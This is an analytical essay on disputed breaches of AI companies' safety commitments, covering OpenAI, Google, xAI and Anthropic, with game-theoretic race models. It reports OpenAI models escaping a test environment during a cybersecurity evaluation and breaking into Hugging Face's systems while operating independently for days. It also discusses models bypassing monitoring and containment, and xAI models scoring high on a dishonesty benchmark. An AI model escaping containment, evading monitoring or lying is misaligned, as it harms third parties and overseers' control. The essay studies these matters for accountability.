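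A company can also get a poor grade without breaking a promise. The index has indicators for whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Mistral came last, and the reviewers faulted its leaders for downplaying the risks of the most advanced AI. It could fairly object that it never promised to share the reviewers' view of those risks. Its objection to their call to publish a full safety framework would be weaker, because it signed the Seoul commitments.

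The assessments use different methods but rank the leading companies in much the same order. Wang and colleagues placed OpenAI just ahead of Anthropic, followed by Google and Meta, and the index differs only in putting Anthropic first. However, the scores for a single company differ widely. Anthropic received 80 per cent for its conduct under the White House commitments, 34 per cent for the content of its framework, and a C+ in the index. A customer who wants the most careful large developer could use any of these rankings, but one who has decided to leave any supplier that breaks a commitment would still have to choose which commitment to judge and how much evidence to require.

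## Disputed breaches of AI safety commitments

The two researchers who scored the White House commitments both wanted an accurate score. In a public accusation, the accuser wants a breach to be found, and the accused company stands to lose if one is. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies, made most of the accusations described here. As the accuser, it is not neutral, and the details of its cases against Google and xAI come from its own account.

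### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and a table lists the risks and safeguards for each. The row for High cybersecurity capability reads roughly as follows.

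| Column of the table | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Associated risk | Many more cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring and containment could undermine its control of every other risk |
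| Safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack without a human directing it.

OpenAI put the misuse safeguards in place but not all of those against misalignment. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI described how it monitored its own staff's use of the model. It added that this monitoring caught problems only after the fact and so would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. The two sides therefore agreed on much of what OpenAI had done but disagreed about whether it had promised more.

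The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, and therefore California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards are required only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In a note in the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards applied to every High model. It said it had only recently realised this and would make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

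Each side can find support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column about risks, while the column about safeguards has no such condition. A reader who treats the safeguards column as a list of duties will conclude that they apply to every High model. But the column's heading describes its contents as risk-specific guidelines, and OpenAI explains elsewhere in the framework that it first identifies how a harm could occur and then chooses safeguards against it. Under that approach, a model without autonomy may not need a safeguard against a harm that requires autonomy.

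An appendix to the framework weakens that argument. It lists five claims by which OpenAI could show that it had sufficient safeguards against a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. If lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement, then the requirement presumably applies to models that lack autonomy. The two readings also place the burden of proof differently, since the critics' reading required OpenAI to demonstrate in a report that the model could not act autonomously, while OpenAI's own reading required nothing until autonomy appeared.

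Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three judged the wording after they knew what was at stake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written when the framework came out in 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the duties for High cyber models but added the word "probably". This suggests that the text left at least one careful reader in some doubt before the dispute began, though that reader still leaned towards the critics' interpretation.

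### Testing for autonomy by proxy

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence holds only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this and relied on proxy evaluations, which measure something easier to measure that should correlate with the capability. It named one, TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

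Other results in the same system card are mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself took this as a sign of improved "long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, it solved none. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

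Proxy tests are a source of ambiguity because people can accept the result and still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose two observers both start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and both accept that a model without it passes the proxy test as safe nine times in ten. The first observer thinks the test wrongly clears one autonomous model in ten. When the model passes, she lowers her estimate to

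0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 per cent.

The second thinks the test wrongly clears four in ten autonomous models, so his estimate falls only to 31 per cent. If both believe that safeguards are needed whenever the chance of autonomy is above 20 per cent, only the second will say the company was wrong to do without them.

OpenAI and its critics could settle the matter if they knew how often the proxy fails. Measuring that would require comparing its results with those of a reliable test of autonomy, and OpenAI was using the proxy because it did not have one. In the earlier models of public monitoring, parties could calculate how severely to punish because they knew the false alarm and detection rates, which neither OpenAI nor its critics could know here.

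OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, saying that it did not yet have evidence that the model possessed the capability. The two capabilities overlap a good deal. A model can count as High for cybersecurity by automating hacking operations from start to finish, and long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, its proxy tests might not have been enough to excuse it from the safeguards.

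California's attorney general could take the dispute to court, where a judge could decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny them. If the court accepted OpenAI's interpretation of the wording, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. An auditor could help by reading the internal tests but, like the court, would have to infer the capability from a proxy.

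### Had a model reached the Critical threshold?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, was also involved.

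The incident raised the question of whether one of the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified standards for adequate safeguards and security. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

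Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that Calvin thought the internal model seemed to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but conceded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the incident satisfied the phrase "of all severity levels", which might require a more severe kind of flaw. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

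The first route to Critical combines several conditions, and each gives the company or a cautious observer a reason to say that a model has not reached the threshold. The attacks must work, cover every level of severity, succeed against many systems, succeed against systems that are hardened and critical, and need no human help. If an observer is 90 per cent sure that a model meets each of these five conditions, and her doubts are independent, she can be only 59 per cent sure (0.9⁵) that it meets them all. Such careful definitions reduce false alarms, but they make it harder for observers to agree that a model has reached the threshold.

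Johnston's concession does not affect the second route, which has no conditions about levels of severity or about many systems. The dispute there is over whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the attack was new enough, and whether an instruction to solve a test counts as a high-level goal. OpenAI gave the critics some support by calling the incident unprecedented and writing that it showed advanced models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". The fact that the models were running with reduced safeguards does not help the company either, because under the framework OpenAI is supposed to test for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and to treat the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound.

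OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) later added to its notice about the incident that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee would review the case under the framework once the technical investigation was complete. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, but it did not name the internal research model. In September, OpenAI said that a different model, Astra, was the first it was designating as Critical, so it had evidently not given the research model that rating. But the critics were asking whether the research model had the capability, and a company can fail to designate a model that does.

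Almost all the evidence that could settle this dispute is private. OpenAI has the records of what the models did, and it enlisted two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Those findings should narrow the dispute about facts, but they need not include a ruling on whether the model met OpenAI's definition. Outsiders also cannot test the research model, which is the best evidence, because OpenAI took the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting it after the incident and restricting access to it.

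The incident also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not met. Johnston therefore asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. On its own reading of its framework, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy, but it could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework does not define. OpenAI said it had left off the safeguards it uses for deployed models because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

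### What "halt further development" requires

OpenAI soon had to apply its promise about Critical models to Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that it now had sufficient safeguards to release it.

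Whether this amounts to a halt depends on how strictly one reads the framework. A strict reader would expect all development of Astra to stop as soon as OpenAI suspected it was Critical, since in February the company had treated "cannot rule out" as enough for a High rating. On a lenient reading, the duty to halt begins only with a firm finding and ends as soon as OpenAI has specified the necessary standards. The framework described in some detail the security practices required for High models but not those for Critical ones, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

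This commitment is weak for observers even when the company acts responsibly, because OpenAI had promised to stop until it had written a standard but had not said how demanding the standard would be. OpenAI reported that the pauses were very expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent. Outsiders can treat these burdens as evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, but not of its compliance, because the amount a company spends doesn't show whether it kept its promise.

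### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. The company committed in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law at least three times during the year.

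This promise leaves less room for interpretation than the one about misalignment safeguards. A reader can check it by looking for a number in a document, without deciding how autonomous a model is or how severe a flaw must be. OpenAI did not claim in its reply that the numbers were there. It said that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific regulatory requirements.

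This reply could mean that ratings under the older framework serve the same purpose as the missing tiers. Comparing the two lists of risks can show to what extent this is true.

| Risk in the 2026 document | Nearest counterpart in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity, rated High or Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical, rated High or Critical; nuclear and radiological risks are only a subject for further research |
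| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 |
| Loss of control | No rated category; related abilities, such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, are subjects for further research |

A Critical rating for cybersecurity could reasonably substitute for a tier on cyber offence, but no one can infer from it which tier OpenAI gave Astra for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just brought to public attention.

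OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. The dispute would then be about whether it had promised to assign tiers or to publish them, and only the company would know whether it had assigned any. An honest company could end much of the argument by publishing the tiers. A regulator could also demand the internal assessments and find out whether they existed when each model was released.

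Checking even such a simple promise requires attention to dates. OpenAI (2026) changed the system card for GPT-6 Astra at least twice in the month it was released, once to describe updated alignment tests and once to add an appendix on a new product. Two people who read the card a few weeks apart could therefore disagree about what it contained and both be right, so a claim that something is missing applies only to the version the accuser read.

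### Google and what counts as a new model

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

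A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked a further question, Google added that it had run extra safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced model for seven days.

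That last step is an inference that the test scores do not prove. A mode that spends more time on each problem can do better than the ordinary version of the same model. An observer would need to compare the new Deep Think with the old one under the same conditions to find out how much the update itself had changed. In addition, ARC-AGI-2 tests puzzle solving, not the ability to build weapons or attack computers.

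But as Gallagher quotes it, Google's promise applies whenever performance rises enough, even if the underlying model is not new and its new abilities are not dangerous. If a company could avoid a fresh evaluation by describing an upgrade as a new mode of an old model, the commitment would rarely apply to the way companies now improve their products. OpenAI's framework deals with this more directly, since it covers significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model if those changes make the earlier reports out of date.

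Google's second answer means it may have kept its word. The quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, and Google said it had carried some out. Outsiders could not see what it had tested or whether the tests covered the risks named in its framework. Unlike the dispute about autonomy, much of this one would be easy to end, because Google knows which model it was running and when it ran the tests, and could publish both facts without revealing how the model works.

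### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The wording of OpenAI's and Google's commitments left a lot to judgement, whereas xAI set a numerical limit. Its safety framework, published in August 2025, based the limit on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on this test.

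A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do, than when it only answers questions. xAI could argue that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor measure of a coding tool. That might justify writing an exemption into the framework, but it is a weaker excuse for releasing the model a week after setting a limit with no exemption.

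Both sides could accept the score and the limit and still disagree about whether this model was covered. A precise number therefore prevents disputes only if the commitment is equally precise about where the number applies. The dispute also differs from one over vague words like "prompt" or "adequate", because readers had to decide whether to accept an exception that xAI announced later, when it needed one.

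xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since she also says that it fell just below the limit, it must be the rate of dishonesty. A result so close to the line raises a problem of measurement. Suppose a test has 1,000 independent questions and a model's true rate of lying is 51 per cent. By chance alone, it would score 49 per cent or lower about one time in ten. If a company tested three such versions and released the one with the lowest score, the chance that at least one would pass at that level is more than one in four. This does not suggest that xAI did so. But an outsider who sees only the final score cannot exclude it, and so a narrow pass is weak evidence that a model is really below the limit.

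SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after xAI released its coding model, so nobody could have used it against the company at the time. xAI's customers, its partners and the governments to which it had made safety promises in Seoul were free to call the release a breach of those promises, but none of them had the authority to decide the question for the others.

### A promisor that judges its own case

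In each of these disputes, the company accused of a breach was also the first to interpret its promise. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, recommends what to do, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decisions on releases, and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

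The group has access to tests and experts that outsiders lack, so its judgement may well be better than theirs. OpenAI cited that judgement when it defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but a company hiding a breach would do the same. If a company would deny a breach whether or not it had committed one, its denial should not change anyone's opinion. A denial is informative only if the company would sometimes admit fault, or if someone independent of the company has checked the evidence.

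Timing also affects how credible an explanation is. If OpenAI had published its reading of "in conjunction with" months before it had a model to release, the explanation would have been good evidence of what it originally meant. Instead, OpenAI published it with the model it excused. Still, OpenAI volunteered that its wording was ambiguous and that its autonomy tests were only proxies. An opportunist might have disclosed neither, and the accusation would then have been harder to make. If observers punish such admissions without giving any credit for them, companies learn to publish less.

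Each new accusation about a vague promise also gives the promisor a chance to clarify what it meant, and a company that does this sincerely could make later disputes easier to resolve. After February, observers knew that OpenAI accepted a duty to provide misalignment safeguards for a High model with long-range autonomy, so Johnston could use the company's own interpretation against it in July. A promisor's interpretation therefore binds it to some extent, if people remember what it said and it does not rewrite the promise first.

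### When a company gives its own model the higher rating

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra differs from the other cases because the company reached the less convenient conclusion. Under its framework, a Critical rating brings stricter duties than a High one, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Its evidence included a perfect score on one public test of hacking ability. Because Astra might have seen material from that test during training, OpenAI also built a version from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then watched Astra find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the rating when the company released the model on 3 September.

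OpenAI produced this evidence itself, and outsiders could check little of it. They may still find it more believable than a denial, because a company that wanted to avoid delays would have had a reason to rate the model High rather than Critical. This argument is not conclusive, because a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. In August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, which would mean observers did not have to rely only on OpenAI's judgement.

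In its notice about the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cited an evaluation of earlier models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The evaluation showed that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at sustaining complex, multi-step attacks. This trend does not show where the Critical level begins, so observers could accept the result and still disagree about a model's rating.

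If an outside tester ran Astra against a well-protected simulated company network and the model took it over without human help, the test would come closer to measuring the capability than the proxies for autonomy did, because the model would have to carry out a whole attack. It would also give outsiders a result that does not depend on OpenAI's private data. Someone could still dispute the Critical rating by arguing that a network without active defenders is not a "hardened target". And if the tester switched off the model's safeguards to measure what it could do, the result would not show whether the safeguards OpenAI released it with were sufficient. A customer who wants to know whether the company kept its promise to reduce the risk before release needs evidence about both the model's capability and its safeguards.

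## Competition, rewritten pledges and the penalties that followed

A company that delays a model to keep a safety promise gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. The more it expects to lose from the delay, the larger a reputational sanction has to be to make it keep the promise. The company can also avoid both the delay and an outright breach by rewriting the promise.

### A race in which developers can make pledges

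*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves it one step forward. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. The developers share a small market benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W steps wins a large prize B, which they split if they tie. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

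The paper's main example uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. If r is 50 per cent, a developer's average payoffs per round are these:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the exchange of warnings between firms A and B, but only when r is neither very low nor very high. If r is below about a third, the risk is worth taking for both of them. If r is above about 78 per cent, developers who imitate whoever earns the most end up working safely without any pledge.

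Punishing all unsafe work would help between those extremes, but it would also discourage worthwhile risks when r is low. Often nobody knows r until a technology is in wide use. Han and colleagues therefore let each developer choose, before the race, whether to offer a pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both offer it, and it slightly lowers payoffs in every round. If one of them then works unsafely, an outside institution can slow it down, or the other developer can do so by giving up some of its own speed. Nobody can punish a developer that openly declined to commit.

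| Strategy | Offers a pledge? | Conduct if both pledge | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | yes | safe, and punishes cheating | unsafe |
| Non-punisher | yes | safe, but never punishes | unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | no | (no pledge) | unsafe |
| Safe without a pledge | no | (no pledge) | safe |

In the model, open risk-takers prevail when r is low, punishers when it is intermediate, and developers who are safe without a pledge when it is high. The payoffs explain why punishers can displace open risk-takers. Two punishers work safely and earn 51 each, minus the cost of the pledge. When a punisher meets an open risk-taker, no pledge is made, so both work unsafely and earn 38.5. A punisher therefore never earns less than a rival that refused to pledge, and making the pledge is worthwhile whenever safe work is better for both. A developer that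 works safely without a pledge would earn only 0.6 against an open risk-taker.

Cheats are harder to deal with. Suppose punishment reduces a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing reduces the punisher's own speed from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. If it reduces the punisher's speed to 0, the cheat wins. Some cheats survive in the model when punishing slows the punisher this much. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could be an effective alternative.

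### When the race has no reliable referee

In this model, everyone recognises a breach correctly. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 overview of this line of research, also notes that the models allow only safe or unsafe development. A developer in these models therefore cannot take moderate care and then argue that it was enough.

We can add errors with the false alarm rate p and the detection rate q used earlier. Suppose observers judge each committed developer once, and a developer they find in breach loses everything. To keep things simple, ignore the cost of the pledge and whatever one developer gains when observers punish the other. At r = 50 per cent, a developer keeps its promise if

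51(1 − p) ≥ 76.2(1 − q).

Observers need to detect only a third of breaches if they never condemn honest developers, but 46 per cent if they condemn one honest developer in five.

False alarms can also stop developers from making the promise at all. An honest developer that signs expects 51(1 − p), and two that openly refuse get 38.5 each, so signing is worthwhile only if p is below about 25 per cent. Both requirements are stricter when the risk of disaster is lower.

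| Risk of disaster r | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating, with no false alarms | Highest false alarm rate at which signing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 60% | 16% | 40% |

Developers who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether to sign the pledge. If observers condemn 20 per cent of honest developers, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 60 per cent should sign, and one that puts it at 40 per cent should refuse.

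*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a detection rate to the race model. Private regulators inspect the developers and slow down any they catch working unsafely. In the paper's example, a detection rate of about 60 per cent brings developers' choices closest to what is best for society. A higher rate makes them work safely even when the risk is worth taking. The model allows for missed violations but not for false accusations against safe developers.

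It also shows that inspectors need a reason to stay alert. If a government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers, good inspections deter unsafe work until there is no one left to catch. The regulator then earns nothing for inspecting well, and unsafe work returns. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators continuously and taking the money back if they miss a breach. This requires the government to eventually find out what the regulator missed.

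People in such a race seem to respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved them ahead faster but raised their chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

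The evidence for these last two patterns is weaker because the researchers found them in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. The participants also saw each other's choices accurately and could not make pledges. But if companies react to rivals in the same way, a company that wrongly believes a competitor is cutting corners may start doing the same.

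### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a capability threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. The new version kept the existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

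Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

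In the race model, a developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do resembles one that always works safely. The new policy is closer to the punisher's conditional pledge. For models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
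| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Developers in the model know whether their rival has made a commitment and kept it. Anthropic has to judge this from outside, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This uncertainty affects its own commitments, because its second promise does not apply if even one competitor with such an AI model reveals too little about its safety work.

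Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the company found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its case was weak because the company was itself uncertain.

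The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have kept the pledge and defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

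His account suggests that a severe consequence can make the evidence worse when the company that made the promise also decides whether the consequence applies. If crossing a threshold means stopping for years, the company has a strong reason to doubt a test that shows it has crossed one. Removing the consequence makes it easier to report high risks honestly, but it also lets the company carry on after reporting them.

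Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused under this uncertainty would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity.

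### Whether rewriting a promise breaks it

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which also included an escape clause if competitors behaved recklessly. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

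Going by the text, one can therefore argue that Anthropic changed a conditional policy by the proper procedure and broke no commitment. But many people had understood the pledge as binding. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company, and argued that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Others wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge.

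Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about reliance, but had seen few details of who had promised what to whom. So observers disagreed about what the promise meant and also about what counted as part of it. Some looked only at the published policy, while others included what employees had said in private.

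The critics also disagreed about whether Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about the change, one reader said people had warned the company that its criteria were too vague. Another replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed clearer criteria that would have worked.

The essay accepts that Anthropic did better to announce the change than to break its promise silently or rewrite it just before a release. But it argues that an honest announcement should not spare the company the consequences. It adds that nearly everyone in the dispute agreed Anthropic should not pause merely because it had promised to, if pausing made no sense.

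In the running game, suppose a firm announces that it will no longer send warnings, and a share f of its partners stop warning it in return. It used to get 2 a month from each partner. It now gets 3 from each partner that still warns it and nothing from the rest, or 3(1 − f) on average. The firm therefore gains from rewriting its promise if fewer than a third of its partners stop warning it. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss begin at the same time. At δ = 0.9, a firm that would lose every partner after a secret breach would never risk one, but it would openly rewrite its promise if only a quarter of its partners stopped warning it in return.

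If observers treat an honest revision as harshly as a breach, companies have less reason to be honest and may never make ambitious promises. But forgiving every honest revision would let companies revise their promises without penalty whenever they found them inconvenient.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and after an initially negative reaction, they decided it was better for the company to admit this than to maintain a pledge it would not follow. Still, they pointed out that the old pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for Anthropic's reputation. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publicly report that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway, which they expected to cause a much smaller reaction.

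To compensate for the lost pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and will grade its own progress. A risk report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

Anthropic can still change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. A new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions, though frequent revisions do not mean a promise is getting weaker.

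### A separate document for the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which might have made it harder for Anthropic to depart from its voluntary policy. But shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy.

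Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures and to deal with differing legal requirements elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it also reduces what the law can enforce. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, and a customer might wrongly conclude that it had kept all its safety promises.

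In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain danger points. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Williams and Freund had worried that competitors would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The institute's finding does not establish that they did, since all four companies faced similar competition and could have reached the same decision separately.

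When several leading companies drop the same promise, each becomes harder to punish. A customer who leaves Anthropic because it no longer promises to pause gains little by moving to OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### Who penalised the companies

Anthropic's business grew rapidly in the months after the revision. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that its revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors had little financial reason to punish the change, because a company that no longer has to pause can sell new models sooner. A revision that loses a company the trust of safety advocates may therefore make it more valuable to its shareholders.

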